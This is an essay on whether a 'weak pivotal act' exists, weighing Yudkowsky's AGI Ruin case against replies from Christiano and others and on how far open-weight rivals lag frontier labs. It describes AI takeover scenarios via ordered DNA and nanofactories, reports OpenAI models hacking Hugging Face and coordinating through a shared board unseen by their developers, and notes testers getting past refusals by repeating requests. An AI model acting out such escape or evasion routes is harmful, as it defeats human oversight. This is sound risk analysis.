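# Weak Pivotal Acts: Can Alignment Research or Regulation Work Before a Rival Deploys a Dangerous AI?

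## What is a pivotal act, and what would make one weak?

In the literature on AI risk, a pivotal act is a deliberate action that decisively improves the odds of avoiding a catastrophe caused by AI, typically by stopping other people from building a dangerous system. A weak pivotal act is one that people could carry out with an AI too limited to do great harm itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2022 that no weak pivotal act exists. If he is right, anyone who hopes to use AI to end the danger must first align a system that could kill vast numbers of people if the alignment failed.

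### Why one careful lab is not enough

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Alignment means making an AI reliably pursue what its developers intend, including when it could do otherwise. Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition, because good behaviour in a system that can't do harm is weak evidence of how a far more capable system will behave when it can. In this literature, a dangerous system is an AI capable enough to cause a global catastrophe if it is not aligned, so even a well-aligned AI can count as dangerous.

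Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gave several reasons to expect an unaligned AGI to kill everyone. First, AI can far exceed human ability. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, surpassed everything people had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself. Second, he argued that a sufficiently capable system would need only an internet connection, not a body or an army. In his illustration, it emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the products, which assemble into the first stage of a microscopic factory. Third, developers would get no second attempt. They can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but a large enough failure in a dangerous one would leave nobody to learn from it. Given these dangers, he sets a low standard for alignment. He would accept an AGI that performed one enormous, useful task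 with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was less pessimistic when he debated Yudkowsky in September 2021. He said in the published transcript (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021) that he thought a wide range of difficulties was possible, and that evidence from the previous decade had pushed him towards thinking the problem was easier.

Even if one laboratory gets alignment right, the danger remains, because other people can build the same kind of system. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky (2021) sketched a scenario in which DeepMind reaches AGI first and holds back from making it more powerful. Another developer gets there a year later, and if it is Anthropic, it may hold back too. About two years after that, the technology starts reaching Facebook AI Research, hobbyists at home, and intelligence agencies that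 steal the code from one another, and at least one of them makes the system more powerful. Restraint by the strongest developers only delays the danger, because the chips that run AI are widely available and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, which reduces the resources needed to build a dangerous system.

Safety therefore depends on the whole field of developers, which makes it hard for any one of them to ensure. A 2023 essay, *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, calls the problem evolutionary because safe AIs, however many exist, make no difference to survival unless they stop a careless rival, meaning a developer that would otherwise deploy a dangerous system without adequate alignment.

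### A term with a guard on it

Yudkowsky wrote up the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics) and making a billion dollars on the stock market all fail this test. A cure for cancer would be wonderful, but it would not help solve the alignment problem.

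Until late 2021, "pivotal" also covered disasters, so an AI destroying the world counted as a pivotal event. Researchers lacked a precise word for only the beneficial actions, so they narrowed the term to actions that secure a good outcome or make one much more likely. The harmful counterpart is now called an existential catastrophe, and "astronomically significant event" covers both. Older discussions that describe pivotal events as easy to bring about may be including catastrophes.

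The term is deliberately narrow. Arbital treats it as guarded, and *Guarded definition* explains that people guard a term when they expect pressure to stretch it. They reserve the word for its narrow meaning and treat stretching it as unusually discourteous. In the page's example, a researcher named Alice argues that an evolutionary biology programme should fund her study of supermarkets, because people are natural objects and shoppers select their food. AI safety grants create an incentive to argue the same way. A paper on truck drivers losing their jobs to robots becomes "relevant" because unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. Each link may hold, but the paper has almost no effect on the outcome, because thousands of other things also affect world economic growth.

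In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon (2022) complained that people were stretching the phrase to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One reply usefully pointed out that a delay can qualify if it is paired with a plan that turns the extra time into a lasting solution. A six-year delay is enough, for example, if humanity has a plan that needs six years. Most regulation only delays AGI, so whether it could count as a pivotal act depends largely on whether such a plan is ready.

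Arbital also illustrates the definition with a deck of cards in which a few aces stand for superintelligences, AIs far beyond human ability, with red for good ones and black for bad ones. Someone deals from the deck until an ace or a card that stops the deal comes up. Voice assistants, chess programs and trading systems are ordinary cards, which come up earlier and more often than aces but don't prevent them. A joker that permanently prevented any ace from appearing would be astronomically significant, though not necessarily good. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the dealing continued. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, and one that slowed the dealing by 1% would hardly count.

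An act can be pivotal by stopping the deal, which is the aim of regulation, or by changing the colour of the aces, which is the aim of alignment research. The card image is less helpful for the middle of the scale because it doesn't specify how far above 51% a card has to reach, and many real proposals would fall in that gap.

### An oracle, fifty uploads and a world government

The most carefully worked example of an AI that is safe but not pivotal is a machine for proving theorems. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, named for the standard axioms of mathematics, is a dialogue in which Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions and Bob keeps finding ways it could cause harm. Alice seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon with one radio link. Bob suspects that it could manipulate the radio waves, so she runs it inside three layers of simulation. He says it could still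 manipulate the people reading its answers, so she limits the answers to a few bits and controls their timing. But even a few bits could steer the choice between two policies. Finally, the machine may only output proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand, a checker turns each proof into a 0 or a 1, and thermite destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this might be safe but says the machine is now useless.

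Alice protests that the machine could push mathematics forward by two centuries. Bob replies that the work at MIRI is in thinking up the right theorems, and that a box that only confirmed them would have put the field ahead by a week, or perhaps a month, over its whole history. If the machine could also suggest theorems, it would become useful again, but it would regain a rich channel for influencing how people design later AIs. In the 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky left the question open, saying that if anyone found a pivotal act consisting only of machine-checkable proofs, it would immediately become the obvious line of research.

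In Arbital's second case, by contrast, an AI cannot model human minds in any detail, but it can build molecular machinery, and it follows an instruction to make a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed. Its operators upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than ordinary people think, so each does more than 800 years of work in one calendar month. The researchers would still have to solve alignment and might fail, but the act is pivotal because it replaces a rushed race between equals with nearly unlimited time to check the work. The objection about pools doesn't apply, since there would be no uploads without the AI. However, the act is not weak, because an AI that can design molecular machinery is well above the level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous.

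Arbital lists a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as a borderline pivotal act. The entry gives no reason, but one may be that such a government would delay the danger without removing it. The delay would last only as long as the government survived and its inspectors missed nothing. This is discouraging for anyone who puts hope in regulation, since no government today has anything near that reach.

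### Three conditions for a weak act

If the hard part is building a powerful AI safely, one approach is to find a pivotal act that needs only a limited AI. According to Arbital, the central question for all limited-AI proposals is which pivotal act could be done by an AI that is much safer to build because it does that one thing and not certain others. Safety alone is easy to achieve, since Google Maps is safe, but Google Maps can't perform a pivotal act.

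In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky made the idea of a weak pivotal act more precise by setting three conditions. The AI must be passively safe. The act must prevent every other AGI from destroying the world, including, in his example, one that arrives a year later. And people must be unable to do it right now without the AI.

A system is passively safe if it lacks the ability to do great harm, whatever it is trying to do. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which he contrasts with a nuclear core that is safe only while its operators maintain the conditions that keep it from melting down. The word "weak" refers to passive safety, not to politics. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Is this a weak pivotal act*, one participant said they had taken it to mean politically inoffensive, and another explained that an act cannot be weak if it would end in catastrophe were the AI unaligned.

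Whether a system is passively safe depends on what it can actually do, and its developers may misjudge that. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), describes how OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company detected this only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. The incident was far from a global catastrophe, but it suggests that a lab may not know the limits of its own systems.

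The post about weak acts also includes a proposal to build self-replicating nanobots that find and eat hostile AGIs and touch nothing else. It fails only on passive safety. The nanobots would stop every rival if they worked, and nobody can build them today. But whatever designs them must be able to release replicating machines across the planet, and one error in what they eat could itself be catastrophic.

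Yudkowsky's example of an AI that fails to stop rivals is GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released when he wrote, answering everything on Twitter with scientifically literate arguments. Such a system would be passively safe by most accounts, and no human staff could match its output. He thought it would be "cool", but that Facebook AI Research would still destroy the world six months later.

A worldwide halt to making advanced chips fails only the remaining condition, because it does not depend on AI. If every government agreed to the halt and kept to it, and algorithms also stopped improving, nobody could build a dangerous system. The plan would also use no AI that could itself be dangerous. Yudkowsky once wrote fiction about a world that did something similar and confined the manufacture of powerful computers to a single hidden base, but he does not expect Earth to do the same.

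The last condition explains why the problem remains, because if people could solve it without AI, they could go and do so. A treaty that worked would still be better than an AI that worked. But "can't do it" covers two different cases, since people can't build nanobots because they don't know how, and can't agree on a chip halt because they are unwilling. An AI that made agreement or enforcement much easier would help, even though it wouldn't make any act newly possible in the physical sense. It is unclear whether that would satisfy Yudkowsky's condition, and this matters for regulation.

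### Two candidates, and the rival who moves first

The first candidate is alignment research done by AI. In 2021 Ngo proposed, as a pivotal act, using AI to make "progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". He hoped that an AI trained mainly to understand the world and answer questions would lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals, and so could be very able without being very dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the task would require an AI more dangerous than one that engineers nanosystems. In 2026 Anthropic described AI agents that already do work of this kind. They search the literature, propose fixes for a model's misbehaviour, and train and test those fixes. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, argues in the newsletter *Import AI 461* that better alignment has to come before AI systems start improving themselves.

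Regulatory monitoring, the other candidate, is official oversight meant to detect and stop dangerous AI development. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues for preferring it because, even if one lab solved alignment, somebody would still have to keep everyone else from running unsafe systems. Rules that could do this could also keep dangerous AI from the leading labs, even if alignment were never solved. To enforce such rules, regulators must know who can build advanced AI, which, as *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* points out, means monitoring either the developers or the hardware. That essay argues for a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, and it values modest rules partly as steps towards a ban. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, AI researcher Andrew Critch prefers steps by many actors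 to a single lab's act.

Alignment research and regulation both face the objection that a rival moves first. An anonymous participant in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* supposes that the nearest competitor is *N* years behind the leader, with *N* less than two. If the leader can already build an unaligned AGI but needs more than *N* years to build an aligned one, then sooner or later a competitor who does not care about safety builds the unaligned kind. A weak act has a similar deadline, since it must take effect after the leading lab can build a dangerous system and before the first rival deploys one. Destroying every AI chip would stop a rival on the day it happened. A finished piece of alignment research would not stop a rival until the rival chose to use it, and a monitoring regime would have to find the rival's project, prove what it was, and shut it down before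 the rival deployed its system.

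## Why did Yudkowsky conclude that no weak pivotal act exists?

Yudkowsky thinks that any AI able to stop every rival in time would be too powerful to be passively safe. He scattered the steps of the argument across several numbered items of *AGI Ruin*. In order, they come to six premises and a conclusion:

1. Soon after the leading developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, others will be able to as well, because the chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. Yudkowsky's figure is five more developers within two years.
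2. If the leading developers hold back, or build only weak and safe systems, they postpone the disaster without preventing it, because somebody else will build the stronger system.
3. So somebody has to stop all the other developers before one of them deploys a dangerous system.
4. People cannot do this by themselves today, because the other developers don't want anyone to stop them and are about as capable as the people who would try.
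5. An AI that could do it would therefore have to work out things that people are not close to working out, which takes great ability.
6. An AI with that much ability is not passively safe.

Conclusion: no AI is both passively safe and able to stop the others, so there are no weak pivotal acts.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Yudkowsky gives the rival's arrival time as six months, one year, two years or three years, but the argument works for any interval too short to solve alignment in. The most doubtful step is from "people can't do it" to "an AI that can do it is dangerous". A pocket calculator does things no person can and is harmless, so Yudkowsky needs a reason to think stopping rivals is a different kind of task.

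### Burning all the GPUs

His usual example of a strong enough act is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors on which companies train and run most AI systems. He imagines an AI that builds nanomachines to find and destroy every one. He doesn't recommend this, because the nanomachines would have to operate all over a complicated world, and he thinks aligning an AI for the job would be needlessly difficult. He offers the example as a "mild overestimate" of the power an AI would need to keep other developers from destroying the world.

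For political reasons, he chose an example he could disown. He wrote that all known pivotal acts are outside the Overton window, the range of proposals people consider respectable to discuss, and that he expects them to stay there. If someone is outraged by the idea of burning all GPUs, he can truthfully answer that he doesn't advocate it. That answer depends on the example being an overestimate of what is needed. If nothing weaker would work, burning all GPUs would be the smallest sufficient act, and he would have to defend it.

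Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, explained why such acts are unacceptable in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply that lists his disagreements mostly without argument. Many of Yudkowsky's examples give one lab overwhelming hard power, which the lab then uses for something modest, such as restricting powerful computers. But the same power would let the lab dictate a new world order, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly governments would respond. This is a good reason not to plan for a pivotal act, but it doesn't make a weak one more likely to exist, because an act that states would resist needs more power.

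Yudkowsky also uses the example to test alignment proposals. He asks how a proposal would help align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world, and says many fail because the system they describe is either too weak to do this or no longer easy to align. The test depends on his estimate of how powerful a system needs to be. He calls the example a mild overestimate but doesn't give the real requirement, so readers can't judge how mild it is. In *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, the LessWrong user lc, who is not an alignment researcher, similarly argues that the dramatic example makes readers overestimate how powerful an AI must be to help. Pausing AI progress, or producing an AI that can align its successor, takes different skills from burning GPUs.

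### Red cars and blue cars

To show that great ability brings danger, Yudkowsky has to rule out an AI that is brilliant at one useful task but helpless at harmful ones. He compares this to a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, which nobody can build because any method for driving red cars also works on blue ones. He claims that the best methods training finds for problems people want solved "readily generalize" to problems they don't want solved. For example, an AI that could design nanomachines to destroy chips could presumably also design some to destroy people.

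He cites no evidence for this besides the analogy. The nearest support comes later in *AGI Ruin*, where he argues that complicated thinking machines all work because of one fairly simple structure, and that this is why general intelligence exists instead of many unrelated special-purpose tools. His evidence is that natural selection shaped human minds for survival and reproduction, and those minds then took people to the Moon. The case is striking because building rockets never helped our ancestors survive or reproduce, but it is only one case. Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy for AI training because developers can deliberately shape what they train, and he prefers the comparison with animal breeding.

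lc thinks the years since 2022 have shown the claim to be wrong in the sense that matters. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on practice environments for particular kinds of work, where a model attempts tasks and the training reinforces whatever succeeds. This is called reinforcement learning. When a company spends more on one skill, such as software development, the model improves at it much faster than at everything else. Some of the gain spills over to other skills, but too little, lc argues, to justify the word "readily". Some of the narrow skills would also help with alignment, such as catching a model that has cheated on its task.

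Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments under lc's post. He granted that developers can train narrow systems such as chess programs, but argued that nobody can get alignment research or a pivotal act out of a model without also making it good at things people would rather it couldn't do. One example is software engineering, which speeds up AI development. Specialised training can push one skill a little past the general frontier, he said, but going much further means improving the model at everything. Another commenter leaned towards lc's view because the training behind OpenAI's o1 and o3 models seemed to carry over so little to other tasks. A third quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has said that his company hopes reinforcement learning across many tasks will produce general ability, as training on huge amounts of text did for earlier models. The labs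 could probably settle much of this by publishing how much software training improves their models at other work, which lc assumes they have measured.

Yudkowsky's argument requires only that the skills that would stop a rival come with the skills that could kill people, and how closely they are linked depends on the skill. In computer security they are nearly the same, because someone who can find a flaw to fix it can also find one to break in. Scientific research and manipulation are less closely linked. Christiano would expect an AI with a humanlike mix of abilities to become superhuman at both around the same time, and either could come first. But developers would be training it mainly for research, giving it research tools and setting many copies to work together. Such an AI might be very useful in a laboratory before it was dangerous to talk to, although nobody knows how big the gap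 would be.

MIRI's overview of the danger, *The Problem*, also predicts that weak AIs will have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills" in different fields, but that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long. Human brains could not easily grow, because a wider birth canal would have made walking harder, but developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by wiring up more chips. If AI does pass that level quickly, a useful, unevenly skilled AI might exist, but people would have little time to use it.

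### A task nobody can rehearse

Yudkowsky also based an argument on how developers train AI. A model learns by attempting a task an enormous number of times, which works only if attempts are cheap and failures do no harm. A million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would cost too much, and developers would not get a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs because, as he points out, people would notice. The AI would therefore have to practise on cheap, safe tasks and then apply its abilities to a huge and unfamiliar one. Its alignment would also have to carry over to that task.

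Christiano replied that developers probably won't build AI that way. He expected them to train early powerful systems on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large collaborative projects, so no single system would have to make the leap. These projects would involve many people at first and become more automated over time. In 2026 lc judged this a very good prediction of how companies went on to train and use their models. According to lc, this approach also widens the range of safe acts, because the work resembles the training and people oversee it.

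The comments contain two replies to Christiano. Under his own post, a reader who agreed with almost all of it took Yudkowsky to mean something else. On this reading, starting with easy tasks offers no protection, because training on them either leaves the AI too weak to build nanotechnology or teaches it the general core of intelligence, in which case it kills people once they set it to work on nanotechnology. The reply under lc's post is that close human involvement suits ordinary science, but racing companies may not maintain it, and a pivotal act still requires trusting an AGI to design and carry out something enormous.

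An AI can also do things that are out of people's reach only because they take too much labour. Yudkowsky assumed that the AI would have to find plans that people could not have found, and so concluded that people could not check them either. In April 2026, lc described models that were far better than lc at finding security flaws in software. They could read a program's entire code and test dozens of cases overnight, and much of their advantage came from never getting tired. Yet they did almost nothing that lc wouldn't have understood, given an explanation.

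An enormous amount of ordinary work might be enough for some acts, such as checking the records of every large data centre, though not for burning GPUs. But such work isn't necessarily safe. Within months of lc's post, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test of the kind of skill lc described.

lc also points out that AI has so far improved gradually, without the sharp jump in ability that Yudkowsky considered likely. One commenter replied that steady progress could still bring sudden danger. Suppose that the danger equals max(0, *x*), where *x* is a measure of capability, so that it stays at zero until *x* becomes positive and then climbs. If *x* starts at −50 and rises by one unit a month, nothing goes wrong for fifty months. The developers' safety methods appear to work throughout, and that record says little about how they will do afterwards. The numbers are invented, and the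 Hugging Face incident suggests that the danger doesn't stay at exactly zero until a threshold. But the example does show why a good record with weak systems can't establish that a stronger one is passively safe.

### Does the failure to name one prove anything?

Yudkowsky wrote that nobody in his community had named a weak pivotal act because "nothing like that exists". He bases this mostly on how much power such an act would take, rather than on the failure to find one. He says there is no reason why a weak act should exist, and no clever hidden reason why one exists but nobody can see it. He also counts the failed search as evidence, writing elsewhere in *AGI Ruin* that such acts are not known, "and not for want of people looking for them".

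A failed search for a weak pivotal act is stronger evidence that none exists if the search was likely to find one. Suppose someone initially assigns probability *p* to a weak act existing, and probability *s* to the search finding it if it does. After the search fails, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*). If *p* is 30% and *s* is 90%, the probability falls to about 4%. If *s* is 20%, it falls only to about 26%.

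Several things suggest the search was closer to the second case. Few people had looked, and in 2022 they were guessing what limited AI would be able to do. Yudkowsky said every known pivotal act is politically unacceptable, so anyone who thought of a weak one might have kept quiet. Researchers did keep some of their disagreements private. One commenter under Christiano's post had privately written a list of objections to Yudkowsky that overlapped heavily with Christiano's, including a doubt that a pivotal act was the only way to prevent unaligned AI. Yudkowsky replied, "Why privately?!", and urged people who thought they had solutions to talk.

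The definition also rules out some candidates, because a weak pivotal act must require AI. If people can describe every step of an act, they can often carry it out themselves. A weak act would therefore have to be something people understand well enough to name but can't do without AI.

Christiano also objects more generally that Yudkowsky is open-minded about the methods a future AI might discover for causing trouble, but much less so about the methods future researchers might discover for preventing it. That seems a fair criticism of the claim that no weak pivotal act exists. It matters less in practice, since a weak act won't help if nobody finds it before someone deploys a dangerous AI.

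### Rivals who don't want to be stopped

Yudkowsky is comparing one lab with another when he says that the other developers are on roughly the same level as the people who would stop them, but governments are far stronger than labs. lc notes that the resources needed to train the most advanced models have grown exponentially since 2022, and that building and deploying them takes close cooperation among hundreds of thousands of people. lc thinks that serious governments could prevent this for more than two years, even if algorithms kept improving. One commenter answered that Yudkowsky never denied that a delay was possible. The commenter added that useful AI may need far fewer chips than are used today, and that eventually somebody in a small country will have enough.

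Governments may not be willing to act. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that persuading the world not to build powerful AI is a difficult policy problem, and that this kind of coordination has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to defect was much smaller. The response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence further. He still thinks ordinary politics has a much better chance of success than Yudkowsky gives humanity overall.

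Two commenters under his post argued over the same example. One pointed out that governments' early responses to COVID-19 ranged from highly incompetent to quite competent, with Taiwan's among the best, and concluded that humans could respond sensibly to AI. The other replied that COVID-19 was easier to handle because governments had experience with similar diseases and cheap, effective measures such as masks, and because the virus could not fight back intelligently.

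A weak AI might also make rivals more willing to hold back, for instance by helping to demonstrate the danger. *AGI Ruin* considers a version of this in which researchers look inside a medium-strength system and see that it is planning to kill everyone. If DeepMind then refused to run it, Yudkowsky wrote, Facebook AI Research would destroy the world two years later anyway. This assumes that Facebook's leaders would see the same evidence and carry on, and that no government would stop them. He had some grounds for pessimism in 2022, when he described them as people who "vocally disdain" all talk of AGI safety. But people who dismiss a hypothetical danger might still respond to evidence that a real system is planning to kill everyone. Yudkowsky is more confident that rivals can't be persuaded than his evidence allows.

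### What does survival require?

Yudkowsky uses two different standards for a pivotal act within a single item. He first asks for an act that would "prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later". A few sentences later, he says that it takes a lot of power to prevent any other AGI "from coming into existence". The second standard is much harder to meet, and survival doesn't require it. Other AGIs could exist without ending the world if their developers aligned them, or if defences were strong enough to contain the ones that went wrong.

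Christiano's central objection is that the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act is "misguided", because aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in several ways, none of which need be decisive. They could advance alignment research, and he expects AI to be very useful for that before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. They could also demonstrate convincingly what an unaligned AI might do, and use up the "free energy", meaning the unclaimed opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if well-defended companies already hold the money and computers that such an AI would need, it has less to seize.

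Christiano rejects the premise that one actor has to stop all the others with a single decisive act, though he never names a weak pivotal act. If that premise is false, it matters much less that weak pivotal acts don't exist.

One commenter under his post replied to the point about free energy that an out-of-control AI could exploit opportunities that people would not let their own aligned AI touch. They might not trust it to secure their nuclear weapons, improve itself repeatedly, or launch self-replicating space probes that nobody could call back. Laws and borders would also restrict it. The only workable defence against hostile nanomachines might be defensive ones that spread through the environment, harm wildlife and cross national boundaries, and the commenter doubted that people would ever release them. An AI might also want something that no human wants, such as an atmosphere without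 oxygen. The defenders would then have no reason to make that change first, and could only hope that preventing it was easier than making it.

The best reply to Christiano is that aligned systems would do only what people permit, which would limit them even if they were as capable as the dangerous ones. How much this matters depends on how large a lead the defenders have. Christiano expects gradual progress, so by the time any AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other systems would either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. Defenders with a large enough lead could safely leave some opportunities alone. But if one system suddenly pulled far ahead, or if attack were much easier than defence in even one field, their restraint could be fatal.

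### A treaty without an AI

Yudkowsky is no less pessimistic in his later book with Nate Soares of MIRI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but the emphasis has moved to politics. MIRI now campaigns for an international treaty to stop the development of more advanced AI. lc cites the book as evidence against Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that people can't just "decide not to build AGI".

Yudkowsky's campaign for a treaty is a smaller change in his position than it looks, and he can still hold that no weak pivotal act exists. In 2022 he had already written that restraint only delays the disaster unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely across the whole Earth. A strict enough treaty would aim for such a halt. It would not be a weak pivotal act, because people could agree to it without any help from AI.

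The treaty does cast doubt on his premise that people can't stop the other developers without an AI's help. If unwillingness is the only obstacle, an AI that helped governments agree would need far less power than one that could burn every GPU.

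## How long would the leading lab have before a rival catches up?

Any weak pivotal act would have to happen in the interval between when the leading lab can build a dangerous system and when the first careless rival deploys one. Nobody has measured this interval because, by most accounts, nobody has yet built a system that could cause a global catastrophe. Researchers have instead measured how quickly developers match one another's existing models. Their estimates range from about seven weeks to 14 months, largely because they measure different things.

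### Who is catching up?

The next lab is the developer in second place. The first careless rival may be that lab or one much further back. Many people behind these labs can't train an advanced AI, but they can download one if its developer publishes its parameters, called weights. Anyone with the hardware can run or modify these open-weight models.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the rival being careless. If the next lab is careful, its arrival does little harm, and labs do sometimes act carefully. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. However, Z.ai did later publish them.

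Open-weight models matter because, among the thousands of people who can download one, somebody will be careless. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer monitor its use, ban anyone or withdraw it, and users can often reverse the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Sometimes repeating the request is enough. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. The institute estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model available only through Anthropic's service.

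The interval would therefore probably end when someone released a dangerous open-weight model, if a careless lab had not already ended it. The open-weight lag is thus a rough upper limit on the interval, and the gap to the next lab is a rough lower limit. The upper limit would rise if developers became afraid of their own models and stopped publishing them. The lower limit holds only if the leader is careful, since a careless leader could deploy a dangerous system before any rival caught up.

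No benchmark can show which developer will be careless, because that depends on what each developer's managers decide when they have a dangerous system and a competitor close behind.

### Yudkowsky's estimates

One of Yudkowsky's two estimates of the time available comes from the 2021 transcript of his discussion with Ngo. They discuss a best case with a "3-month to 2-year period" when very few developers have AGI and can all decide not to make it dangerously powerful. The period ends when too many developers have AGI for this restraint to hold, so its length is close to an estimate of when the first careless rival arrives. The estimate is optimistic, since Yudkowsky assumes that people have already solved many other social problems.

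Yudkowsky estimated in 2022 that five more developers would be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading lab, though some of them might choose not to. *AGI Ruin* adds that even if somebody stopped Facebook AI Research, an "eager open-source collaborative" could destroy the world a year later.

He doesn't derive any of these numbers, but GPT-4 allows a rough check on the figure of five developers. Within two years of its release in March 2023, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI had announced models that scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Meta had also matched GPT-4, though *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a different benchmark, found that this took more than a year. At least four developers had therefore caught up, so five was a reasonable guess for an ordinary commercial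 model. A dangerous system might spread more slowly if its developer kept it secret, because rivals couldn't study what it did, as they could with GPT-4 once OpenAI was selling access to it.

### The next lab is about level

Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the index, has also tracked how long each model stayed in first place. GPT-4 led for about a year. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

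Seven weeks only approximates the gap between labs. The count is of models, so it probably includes cases where a lab replaced its own leading model, which makes rivals look faster than they are. But rivals may have matched the leader some time before they released something better, which would make them look slower.

The scores are so close that their order hardly matters. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The uncertainty range around each score is more than ten points wide. All four models came out within nine weeks of one another. Meta, whose researchers were Yudkowsky's standard example of a careless rival, had reached a score that Anthropic had passed only two months earlier. If any of these companies turned out to be careless, the leading lab would have less than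 the three months at the low end of Yudkowsky's best case.

### Open-weight models are three to seven months behind

Measuring how far open-weight models lag takes more care, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI therefore averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. They tested this by resampling the benchmark results many times and recalculating the scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

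By this method, open-weight models were four months behind on average. The test is lenient because a model can pass it while losing 95% of the comparisons. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model to score higher, the average lag rose to six months. An earlier Epoch analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025 found an average of three months, so the lag has not obviously been shrinking.

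*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a later measurement, from 3 December, based on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Nobody had published a better open model by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

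In June, Dborin (2026) forecast in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that the lag would reach zero on that date. He extended the trend on another Artificial Analysis index, where the lag had been shrinking since 2024, but he didn't believe the result. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. He was right to doubt the trend, since the lag on Raschka's index was still about three months on 3 December.

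Hacking ability is worth measuring separately because an AI that can break into computers can steal money, data and other AI models. AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks, ranging from work that a data analyst could manage to problems that usually require more than ten years' experience. The open model GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on simulated computer networks. In one simulation, a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

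AISI therefore finds that open models lag by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It considers the simulations weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them, and notes that a model may stall either because it can't solve a step or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

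The lag on hacking doesn't seem to have shrunk further since then. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch's Barry found by November that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on his measure, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The British institute and its American counterpart also tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks.

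Across open and closed models, Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) estimates that tighter American rules on renting chips and new defences against copying could increase the Chinese lag from between three and six months to about nine.

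### Why benchmark scores are a poor clock

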